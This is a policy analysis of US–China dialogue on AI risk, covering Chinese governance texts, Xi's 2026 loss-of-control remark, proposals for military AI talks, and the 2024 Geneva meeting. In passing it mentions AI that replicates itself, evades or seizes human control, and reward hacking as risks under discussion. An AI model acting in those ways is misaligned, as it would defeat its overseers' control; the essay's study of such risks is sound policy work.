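The inference from the overlap in companies is weaker. A company has to pass the standard before it can launch a chatbot in China, so it has a strong reason to help write it whether or not its engineers worry about runaway AI. A laboratory whose model censors questions about Taiwan may also test whether the model gives help with pathogens. Colville acknowledged that companies have internal benchmarks, and he supported talks about catastrophic risk. He added that one strategist lists AI that helps an authoritarian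 state shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. That danger is serious, but it doesn't involve mass casualties and isn't the kind of risk Sheehan and Singer were looking for.

### Xi's remark on loss of control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The line comes near the end of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), which is mostly about growth, open-source technology and help for developing countries.

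Within weeks, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) put the remark at the top of a list of hopeful signs. The memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. It compiles Chinese statements that show a desire to coordinate, such as a UN ambassador's call in 2023 for a "stop button". MIRI wrote that Xi had warned that AI could escape human control. Its quotation joins two of his sentences with an ellipsis, which doesn't distort them much. A second quotation, about laws, early warning and keeping AI "always under human control", stops just before a more important sentence, in which Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials regularly make that complaint about American export controls, although Xi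 named no country. MIRI quoted his warning about the shared danger but not this complaint, which he made in the same paragraph.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum on a Stanford website, Arcesati, who had written for CSIS in 2024, said Xi had made his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. She was still not convinced that he meant what AI safety researchers mean, which is systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. His distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks might suggest that he did. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power.

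"Control" is nearly as ambiguous as *anquan*. In Chinese policy, Arcesati noted, it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, and writers generally treat it as anything short of control. Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, out of concern that terrorists will obtain it through AI.

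Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, saw a subtle but meaningful shift, because safety had usually come at the bottom of leaders' speeches. She attributed it partly to the progress of Chinese models. Beijing could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while its models lagged, but now it wants a credible claim to global leadership and has to address other countries' concerns. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Either way, it would give Chinese officials a reason to discuss these risks in official talks.

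### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on all these readings. It compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. The researchers went through them line by line and tagged 430 passages by risk and governance approach, using categories adapted from AGORA, a CSET tool, and one they added, "dangerous capabilities". They then rated the overlap between the two countries in each category as strong, moderate or weak. Two of the researchers judged each case separately and resolved their differences by discussion, but they did not calculate a formal measure of agreement.

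Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on two risks, lack of transparency to users and poor reliability. They rated overlap moderate on dangerous capabilities, bias, weak cybersecurity and a few other risks, and weak on privacy. Within dangerous capabilities, agreement varied widely. On chemical and biological weapons they saw fairly strong agreement, although American documents discuss them more. Their Chinese evidence included the February 2024 sentence that CSET's summaries leave out, and they noted that the later draft removed it. They also found that a state institute's safety benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under content security, near gambling and pornography. They found little evidence of Chinese concern about AI that replicates itself or evades human control, which they called "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

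The American and Chinese documents come from different kinds of sources. Executive-branch documents, especially Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while company documents supplied nearly half of the Chinese ones. The study therefore largely compares the Biden administration with Alibaba and Tencent. Donald Trump has since rescinded Biden's order. The collection also predates both versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, so the finding on self-replication would probably be less stark today. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged that the documents keep changing, that they may not show how rules work in practice, and that the subjects on which the two sides agree aren't necessarily the most valuable to discuss.

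### How the choice of texts affects the answer

Each reading rests on a different pile of documents:

| Reading | Main texts | Audience of the texts | What the analysts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Five standards texts, three of them drafts | Chinese companies and standards bodies | Worry about objectionable content |
| Arcesati and Creemers | Article, white paper, vice minister's remarks, cabinet readout | Chinese officials, scholars and public | Information control, growth, rivalry |
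| Sheehan | Scientists' papers, Party decision, international declarations | Mixed | Growing concern about extreme risk |
| Sheehan and Singer | Framework 2.0 | Mainly Chinese regulators and developers | Content first, more on weapons and loss of control |
| China Media Project | Final standard, sample test questions | Chinese companies | Political control |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | 44 policy and company documents | Domestic, by design | Partial overlap, little on loss of control |
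| MIRI | Speeches, statements, scholars' warnings | Often foreign | Willingness to coordinate |

Siddiqui's group excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. MIRI, by contrast, drew heavily on statements from Davos, the United Nations and the Shanghai conference, where Chinese officials want to look responsible. MIRI also chose statements that seemed promising, so its memo shows that such statements exist but not how typical they are.

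CSET's selection of documents is also biased, but in the opposite direction. The final TC260 standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion, so a sample of such standards will almost by definition include content control. If CSET had added the first AI Safety Governance Framework, it could have kept its sentence about the standards, but it would also have had to account for a document that raises the possibility of AI seizing control from humans.

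CSET probably passed over the Framework because it already had an official English text, so the collection favors documents that Beijing did not prepare for foreigners. This helps in judging sincerity, because a rule on data sampling is unlikely to have been written for diplomatic purposes. But some Chinese texts without an official English version do address control. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) covers a TC260 document on AI ethics whose minimum requirements begin with maintaining human control.

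The choice of texts can't explain everything, since Sheehan and Singer studied a document full of catastrophic risks and still agreed with CSET about what drives the binding rules. The remaining dispute is over how much weight the warnings carry. Sheehan suggested two tests in 2024: whether China would create or strengthen institutions for the safety of the most advanced AI, and whether its regulations would require developers to test for such risks. China now has the China AI Safety & Development Association, which it presents as its counterpart to the American and British safety institutes and which MIRI considers a hopeful sign. But the standard that took effect in November 2025 has no test for weapons or loss of control. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank has written that people could lose control of AGI, but it gives the risk a medium-to-low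 priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

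## What did CSET and CSIS say before 2023 about AI safety talks with China's military?

TC260 and the Chinese ministries write AI rules for companies, universities and research institutes, not for the PLA. Before 2023, researchers at CSET and CSIS argued that Washington should talk to the PLA about AI, because an accident in one country's weapons could start a war with the other. They doubted that the PLA would agree to talks, and the CSET researchers also warned that helping China with safety could give it better weapons.

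### Accidents that could start a war

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania set out the case for such talks in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a 2019 CSET policy brief. They worried most that the United States, China and Russia might rush to field barely tested AI systems. Such a system could fail in ways its makers never saw in the laboratory, and an enemy could corrupt its data or exploit quirks in its algorithms. Once several countries had deployed AI, their systems might also react to each other unpredictably and escalate a confrontation that neither side wanted. Terrorists could acquire the same technology and would be unlikely to follow the laws of war.

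Imbrie and Kania's most alarming example was Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that can navigate by itself and that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. In CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a shorter article based on the brief, they imagined the drone going off course into another state's waters.

Other CSET authors made related arguments. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned about AI in power plants, hospitals and financial markets as well as in weapons. At a March 2021 panel, *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, Helen Toner named proliferation, or AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, as one of two broad kinds of risk from military competition in AI. Imbrie and Kania thought any catastrophe would come mainly through war between states.

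### The measures Imbrie and Kania proposed

They wanted governments to start with talk and to share technology only if the talk went well. The article and a summary of the full brief, Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, describe these measures:

- Agree on definitions of basic terms, and translate each other's work. Imbrie and Kania had noticed that Chinese discussions of AI safety include social stability, the same ambiguity that later troubled translators of *anquan*.
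- Run joint research projects on selected subjects, such as how to verify that a self-driving vehicle works as intended.
- Hold Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues on specific technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. Another is how people can supervise systems whose work they can't check step by step.
- Develop shared methods of testing and evaluating AI, first for civilian products and eventually in talks between militaries.
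- Add AI to the existing US–China and US–Russia dialogues on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and strategic stability.
- Borrow from the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allow each other's unarmed observation flights, to make military AI more transparent.
- If all this works, open channels for sharing research that prevents accidents, such as fail-safe mechanisms.

They attached conditions to the talks: each exchange should be reciprocal, participants should guard against espionage and technology transfer, and talks in China on AI ethics and safety should address the government's use of facial recognition against Uyghurs. They meant these conditions to make the talks safer and more useful, and none required China to make concessions on trade or technology. The brief therefore treats the danger as a reason to cooperate. They also found a problem in Washington, where no single office seemed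 to keep track of the unofficial dialogues.

Unofficial groups have since taken up several of the ideas. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which Sisson dates to October 2019 in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, produced a glossary close to what Imbrie and Kania wanted on definitions. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years on a white paper about testing, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). It came out of talks among academics, so it shows that experts from these countries could discuss weapons testing but doesn't commit the PLA or the Pentagon to anything.

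### How better testing could help a rival

Imbrie and Kania wrote that cooperation on safety can prevent accidents and miscalculation. They also named the main objection to their proposals, which is that such cooperation can make machine learning more reliable and so let rivals deploy military AI "more quickly and effectively".

Shared test methods are an example of how both could happen. Suppose a Chinese warship has a system that uses radar to decide whether an approaching object is a missile. The navy's engineers test it on 1,000 recorded approaches, 900 in clear weather and 100 in heavy rain. It misjudges 9 of the first group and 20 of the second, for an overall error rate of 2.9 percent, which looks good. American experts then suggest reporting the results separately for each kind of weather. They share no code or data, but the Chinese engineers now see that the error rate is 1 percent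 in clear weather and 20 percent in rain.

If the Chinese navy was about to install the system on every ship, the advice may save an American aircraft that flies past one of those ships in a storm. But if Chinese admirals were holding the system back because they couldn't tell when it would fail, the advice removes their reason to wait. They can switch it on in clear weather while engineers collect more data on rain. American pilots then face a working automatic defense that the Chinese navy wouldn't otherwise have had.

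The value of sharing the method therefore depends on how willing the rival is to field a weapon it doesn't trust. Imbrie and Kania put that question beyond the scope of their paper and recommended it for further study. Without an answer, their trade-off can't be settled for China or Russia.

According to Gupta, the brief also favored a common understanding of how each country weighs false positives, such as taking an airliner for a missile, against false negatives, such as missing a real missile. Knowing this could keep one side from mistaking the other's overly sensitive software for hostile intent. But this information is riskier to share than a test method, because it would also show an attacker which navy is slower to fire.

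Imbrie and Kania cited the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, as a precedent for sharing technology with an adversary. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and offered to share them. The comparison somewhat understates the risk of sharing AI safety methods, because good testing usually leads to a better weapon, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more accurate.

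Later authors have applied the same worry to advanced AI in general and tried to sort topics by risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares the problem to seat belts and brakes, which let people drive faster. RAND considered nontechnical subjects safer, such as risk management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and lessons from running a safety institute, but thought even some of these could speed up Chinese deployment. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* also warns that participants may reveal how capable their own country's systems are. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that research on protocols and on verification mechanisms, which would let each side check the other's promises, is particularly suitable for cooperation.

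Despite this concern, in July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander listed AI reliability failures among the shared technical risks that the new official dialogue should cover. By RAND's reasoning, the technical exchange they propose is the riskier kind of talk.

### Fedasiuk's argument about AI accidents

Ryan Fedasiuk, then a research analyst at CSET, made the accident argument to a wider audience in *Foreign Policy* in April 2022. In CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), he used civilian AI failures to warn about military ones. Machine learning systems break easily even in good conditions, and one international body had logged more than 1,200 reports of AI causing safety, fairness or other problems since 2017. He argued that mistakes would be more likely and do more harm in a military crisis, where people have little time and poor information. A weapon on high alert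 might misclassify a routine incident as an attack and respond automatically.

He recalled that human judgment had narrowly kept some of the worst nuclear false alarms of the Cold War from escalating. Both countries still required a human decision in nuclear command and control, but not in some shipboard defense systems, which could be involved in a naval confrontation.

Fedasiuk called the threat "existential", which goes further than his evidence. The 1,200 reports, which include car accidents and biased hiring software, show that AI fails often but not that a failure would lead to nuclear war. A ship that shoots down an aircraft by mistake causes a catastrophe only if the two governments then escalate. His recommendations fit this more limited danger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022), he wanted Washington and Beijing to clarify their AI processes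 and principles and set up a formal crisis communication mechanism with direct channels. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents more than four years later, in September 2026.

Fedasiuk had also spoken with retired Chinese military leaders over the previous six months. They regarded the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as a bad-faith attempt to get around multilateral negotiations on limiting autonomous weapons. American observers doubted that China was serious about those negotiations. Beijing wanted to ban only autonomous weapons that nobody can recall and that kill indiscriminately, a category that includes very few weapons.

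### Allen's account of two refusals

A month later, CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* gave a less balanced account of the distrust. Gregory Allen, who wrote it, had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before joining CSIS, and later hosted the AI Policy Podcast.

Allen began with the risk that a Chinese early-warning system might wrongly report an American surprise attack, and that China might then start a war by striking in what it believed was self-defense. The United States couldn't solve this problem alone, even if the Pentagon eliminated every accident in its own AI. In March 2021, a commission on AI created by Congress had recommended that the Pentagon discuss AI and crisis stability with the PLA.

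Prominent Chinese figures seemed to want the same thing. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2020 that China and the United States would almost certainly need more rules on AI and other fields. Fu Ying, a senior legislator, had published similar appeals. In November 2021, the Party-owned *Global Times* praised China for urging the United Nations to regulate military AI.

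Allen then disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA for a dialogue on AI risk while he worked there, and that the PLA had refused both times to allow the subject on the agenda. He wrote that the requests and refusals were not classified, but that the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

He attributed the contrast partly to the PLA's separation from the foreign ministry. Chinese diplomats can't speak for the PLA with authority, so their statements at the United Nations can't replace talks between the two militaries. He also saw a gap between China's words and its actions on autonomous weapons. China's papers for the UN talks in 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using them but not on developing them, and Chinese companies were exporting weapons that they advertised as able to kill autonomously.

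Allen's main explanation was that Beijing had little reason to take part. The United States already published a good deal about its efforts to make military AI safe. China was winning praise abroad for calling for dialogue, and it could keep that praise without the drawbacks of a real discussion. He ended by arguing that if nobody could persuade the PLA to talk, the world should at least know who was refusing. He wanted publicity to make refusal less attractive, but he did not propose offering China anything in exchange for the talks, which would address a danger to both countries.

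### Other reasons the PLA may have refused

Allen was in a position to know about the requests, and his claim was specific enough for either government to deny. But it is one former official's account, and he gave no dates, named no meetings and quoted no Chinese reply. If he is right, the PLA twice kept AI off an agenda, which is a weaker claim than his subtitle, "China's Military Does Not Want to Talk". He also inferred the PLA's motive, so his account doesn't establish why it refused.

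The Chinese statements Allen cited don't quite support the inference. Zheng reported in *China-US relations* that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued for finding "an appropriate governance path" for AI weapons. Zhou was writing a newspaper article, and the *Global Times* was reporting on the United Nations. In the passages Allen used, nobody offered talks between the PLA and the Pentagon. If diplomats can't speak for the PLA, as Allen argued, the PLA broke no promise by declining. His stronger point is that Xi Jinping leads both the Party and the state and could have told the PLA to attend. In 2024, Xi himself accepted the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

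Other explanations are plausible. The retired officers whom Fedasiuk met thought the Pentagon was using its ethics principles to avoid real limits on weapons. Serving officers who agreed with them would have seen little point in discussing those principles in private. The PLA may also have feared revealing weakness. Most of the Chinese defense experts in a later CSET study thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and the side that is behind has more to lose by describing its test procedures. Or the PLA may not have had a settled position to discuss. By mid-2024 it had still not published official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled warfare.

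These motives call for different responses. Publicity might work on a government that wants a good reputation without giving anything up, but it would probably confirm the suspicions of officers who already think Washington is acting in bad faith. With those officers, it would make more sense to move the subject to a multilateral forum when two countries get stuck, a lesson Gupta reports from Imbrie and Kania's brief. An army that fears exposure might find it easier to start by discussing definitions than test results.

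### Chinese defense experts' own doubts

Allen complained that the United States knew very little about how well the PLA tests its AI or how seriously it takes the risk of accidents. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) gives a partial answer. Sam Bresnick, a CSET research fellow who had proposed topics for official talks in 2023, read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. All the articles date from 2020 to 2022 and overlap with the years when Allen says the PLA refused to talk.

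Many of the authors worried about the same accidents as the Americans. They feared that biased algorithms could raise false alarms, and that unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely. One concern was that nuclear command or early warning systems would use AI whose reasoning nobody can explain, which is almost exactly Allen's scenario. Some wrote that losing control of AI systems could increase the risk of escalation. Others worried about terrorists acquiring the technology.

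The experts were also frank about China's practical problems. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training weapons, and data from exercises may not resemble a real battle. Authors from a naval academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. The experts considered China's standards for testing military AI inadequate, and pointed out that engineers can't test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Some wanted to test each part separately before combining them into a larger system, though a drone that works alone may still fail in a swarm.

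Bresnick did not claim that the authors influence the PLA, and he cautioned that many had no access to secret programs and that censorship may have removed some opinions. His search may also have favored worried authors. It looked for articles that paired AI with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and people who write about strategic stability tend to write about what could upset it. But the articles were for Chinese specialists, and over three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies, so they are better evidence of sincere concern than speeches at the United Nations. At least part of China's defense community shares the worry, though the articles don't establish whether the officers who turned down the Pentagon did.

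Despite their doubts, most of the experts appeared to favor developing military AI as the PLA's best chance of winning future wars. Part of their complaint about untrustworthy systems was that soldiers wouldn't use them. This bears on the question that Imbrie and Kania left open in 2019. If distrust does keep the PLA from using some of its AI, better tests could put more of it into service. But an army whose own experts fear false alarms has a reason to listen to advice on preventing them.

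Bresnick favored talks. He thought binding military agreements would be difficult in the climate of 2024, but suggested discussing limits on AI in nuclear command, confidence-building measures, and standards for testing military AI. Limits on AI in nuclear command would give the PLA no new capability, but testing standards could help it, because the Chinese authors ranked the lack of them among the most serious obstacles to the way the PLA plans to fight.

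## Why did the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, produce no agreement?

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also promised to resume military contacts and to cooperate against the fentanyl trade. The top generals spoke by telephone in December, and lower-level defense officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The AI talks took six months to arrange. Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, the two countries' top diplomats, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold them, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (2024).

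In a Nikkei Asia op-ed on 12 December 2023, Sam Bresnick, the CSET researcher who later surveyed Chinese defense experts, urged both governments to use the opening. According to CSET's summary, *U.S. and China must seize opening to discuss military AI risks* (2023), he wanted to begin with small steps on common interests that could build trust. He expected trouble because China had been reluctant to discuss AI risks, the PLA reveals little about how it tests AI, and American politics might change.

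The Geneva meeting was as modest as Bresnick advised, but it was poorly suited to his subject, military AI. Neither government's list of participants includes its defense ministry or armed forces. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that American officials had said the delegates would discuss AI's military uses. If they did, they did so without the people who would have to act on the discussion.

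### What Washington ruled out beforehand

The Geneva talks produced no agreement mainly because the United States did not seek one. On a press call the Friday before, American officials said the talks would not be "focused on any particular deliverables". They ruled out any joint research or technical collaboration, and said that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies include controls on advanced chips, the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss.

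The talks were meant to be an exchange of views. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day before the meeting, described its purpose in similar terms. Keaten (2024) reported in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* that the Americans planned to describe their requirement for safety tests and the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies. When asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, an official declined to "prejudge any specifics", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

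The officials gave two reasons for going: communication about critical AI risks could make the world safer, as earlier contacts with competitors had done, and the United States was "in a competition to shape the rules of the road". The second reason probably made a joint text less attractive, since Beijing would have helped to write it.

China does not seem to have expected an agreement either, and none was on offer at Geneva. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, wrote a week after the talks that both countries had "set the bar low" and described the participants as mid-level officials (RSIS, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, 2024).

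### What each government reported

The two governments published separate statements about the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania posted its statement on social media, and Geopolitechs reproduced it in Chinese and English. The White House published a short statement.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
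| Others taking part | Commerce Department | MOST, MIIT, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Party's foreign affairs office |
| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if people are to benefit from it | AI should be "people-centred", and the United Nations should lead in governing it |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
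| Further contact | Keep lines of communication open as part of managing competition | Carry out what the leaders agreed near San Francisco |

Both accounts called the discussion constructive and acknowledged that AI brings benefits and risks. Each left out the other side's complaint. Neither gave a date for a second meeting, though the Chinese text called this the "first meeting" of a dialogue.

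The American complaint was vague. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. They mentioned China's digital surveillance and some American lawmakers' worry that Beijing might back political deepfakes, but pointed out that China, unlike the United States, had banned manipulative fakes. On the press call, an official had complained that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The delegates may have been more specific in private, but the public complaint contained little that Beijing could respond to.

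China's complaint was about American export controls and probably also Biden's August 2023 order restricting investment in Chinese AI. In the English version on Geopolitechs, the two sides discussed AI risks, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern". The Chinese phrase, *gezi guanqie* (各自关切), means each side's own concerns, which better describes a meeting where one government raised misuse and the other raised trade restrictions.

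A joint text would have had to include both complaints or leave both out. Without them, the governments could have agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, but they had already done so in the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They also disagreed about who should make international rules. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum, which Keaten and Chan thought could sideline the United States.

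### Technical experts and diplomats

A different explanation became common two years later, when the governments were preparing to talk again. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that Washington had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing had sent foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. He thought the two sides had expected different conversations. MacCarthy and Schonander also called the meeting a "mismatch" and said this had turned the discussion toward politics and trade.

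The readouts support only part of this. Yang Tao handles relations with the United States and its neighbors, so he could be expected to raise his largest complaint about Washington, and the Chinese account confirms that his side did. But Beijing also sent people from MOST, MIIT and the CAC, which write most of China's binding AI rules. On the American side, Chhabra and Center held jobs that combined technology with security and diplomacy, and neither was a laboratory scientist. Officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, accompanied them.

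The account could still be right, because the lists name institutions but few people. A ministry that writes testing rules may send someone from its international office who has never tested a model. MacCarthy and Schonander are less reliable when they write that the meeting focused on military applications. Neither readout mentions these, and neither delegation was equipped to discuss them.

Washington had ruled out an agreement before the talks, so better-matched delegations would not have produced one. The mismatch does more to explain why the exchange of views seems to have been thin.

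### What CSET and CSIS analysts said about the meeting

CSET's analysts judged the Geneva talks by what they might lead to. In an Associated Press article dated the day of the meeting, Bresnick said American officials could use such meetings to "get a better sense of China's approach to defining and mitigating AI risks" (CSET, *China and US envoys will hold the first top-level dialogue*, 2024). This is a low standard that a meeting can satisfy without an agreement. It also fits Bresnick's earlier worry about Chinese opacity, because officials who know little about the other side's methods can gain from simply listening.

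Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, said the "real verdict" on the talks would be "whether they continue into the future", as quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Foreign Policy also interviewed her for a 24 May article about the AI talks and a parallel meeting on climate, which CSET lists as *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). In a copy of the article posted by the Rawabet Center, she gave a cautious reason for the talks, saying that both subjects cross borders and that the two countries "could have shared interests" in them, which was true of few issues by then.

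CSIS's AI Policy Podcast discussed the talks on 3 June 2024, for about eight and a half minutes of a 21-minute episode (*AI Seoul Summit, U.S.-China AI Safety Readout, and the Zhousidun Dataset*). The episode description gives the topic but no opinion, and CSIS does not appear to have published a written analysis of the meeting. The quoted remarks by Bresnick and Toner do not touch on export controls. The explicit arguments about linking chips to safety came mostly from analysts elsewhere.

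By Toner's standard the talks failed. Harjani had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend them, and the newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2026 that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* judges the talks more favorably, arguing that the meeting mattered because it happened at all and that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Neither readout names any such areas. Contact between leaders continued, however, and produced the human control statement in Lima six months later.

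### The Chinese argument about restrictions

Chinese commentators blamed Washington for how little the talks achieved. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a report in the Party-owned Global Times, quoted two scholars at state institutions. Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said the United States tended to weaponize AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought American hardliners would not change their attitude, but said China still hoped to cooperate.

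The newspaper cited a Reuters report from earlier that month on preliminary American plans to restrict access to the most advanced AI models. Washington had already revised its chip rules several times in eighteen months, out of concern that China would use the chips for military purposes. In January the Commerce Department had proposed requiring cloud computing providers to identify their foreign customers, which critics saw as a step toward controlling access to computing power, according to ICAS (2024). ICAS expected many more controls by the end of the year, despite the cordial tone in Geneva.

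The article doesn't explain how a chip rule would stop two governments from discussing, say, engineered pathogens. The reason may be distrust of the other side's purpose. To talk seriously about testing, Chinese officials would have to describe what their companies' models can do and where they are weak. If the department that administers export controls is at the talks, they may fear that their answers will help it write the next rule. MacCarthy and Schonander address this problem from the American side, arguing that Washington should not use safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities.

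However, the controls explain guarded talks better than they explain a refusal to discuss shared dangers. China came to Geneva while the controls were in force, and the same article said China wanted more cooperation. Lifting them would not have settled the dispute over the United Nations or answered the complaint about misuse. An epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help would also be just as dangerous to China whether or not its companies could buy American chips.

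### The chips-for-safety exchange

If Beijing wants chips and Washington wants safer Chinese AI, an obvious deal is to trade one for the other. Singer wrote that such a deal was rejected in 2024. The Geneva readouts mention a Chinese protest but no offer, so they don't show whether anyone formally proposed the deal there.

The main argument for offering China something valuable in return for demanding obligations is that it might then agree to tests or inspections it would otherwise refuse. The Geneva talks gave Beijing no relief, and Washington came away with only an exchange of views.

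The bargain is difficult because one half is easier to check than the other. Suppose Washington licenses 50,000 advanced chips for Chinese cloud companies. In return, Beijing promises that Chinese developers will test every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen, and will hold back any that fail. Beijing can count the chips when they arrive. To check the promise, American inspectors would need to know which models exist, including those that laboratories use only internally. They would also need to confirm that the tests were hard enough and that companies released the same models they had tested. If no model failed in a year, it could be because the models were safe, the tests were too easy, or companies weren't reporting failures.

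The technology makes this worse. Singer pointed out that tests for extreme risks are still largely unstandardized in both countries. After release, developers update models and users discover new abilities in them. Most leading Chinese models are also free to download, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies, so even an honest test before release doesn't show what a model will do later.

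Timing adds to the imbalance. If Washington concludes after a year that Beijing has cheated, it can stop further shipments, but the chips already delivered stay in Chinese data centers, where they can train more capable models. A failed deal could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Beijing would also have reason for doubt, because it could carry out every test it promised and then see a new US administration tighten the controls again.

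Critics have further reasons to object to trading chips for safety work. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that binding commitments can hurt the side that honors them and help the side that doesn't. This risk applies to any formal agreement, not only one involving chips, and is greatest where neither side can check the other's compliance. A trade could also reward China for precautions it needs for its own protection. Once Chinese officials know they can exchange safety work for chips, they have some reason to delay that work until they get the chips.

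MacCarthy and Schonander prefer what Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls "parallel" action, in which each country takes precautions because it considers them worthwhile, whether or not the other does the same, and tells the other what it is doing. This avoids most of the verification problem, since a country that tests its models for its own protection has less reason to fake the tests. It also achieves less, because neither government could hold the other to any commitment.

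Some people who reject trading chips for safety still support talks. Singer dismissed the trade but called for a conversation about extreme risks in the same article. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants tighter export controls and also favors safety talks that leave the controls out. The Biden administration declined to bargain over chips and kept the controls off the Geneva agenda, but it still thought the channel was worth opening.

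### RAND's proposal for lower-risk engagement

Eight months after the Geneva talks, RAND published a proposal for discussing AI safety with China without sharing technology that would make Chinese AI more capable. The US delegation in Geneva had already ruled out technical collaboration. RAND explained why such a limit makes sense and what the two countries could still usefully discuss.

It mainly warned that safety techniques often improve performance too, and gave three kinds of examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to be good at them. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful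 to developers who lack advanced chips. A careless safety exchange could therefore weaken the export controls without any negotiation over them.

RAND accepted that secrecy may only delay China's skilled researchers in discovering most of these methods, but thought a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster.

The proposal drew on the history of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the two countries cooperate on the locks, while a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Some American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND concluded that the United States should get to know Chinese specialists before it urgently needs their help, even if the meetings only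 repeat points of agreement. On this view, the Geneva talks were worth holding even though they produced no agreement, but a single meeting would do little good.

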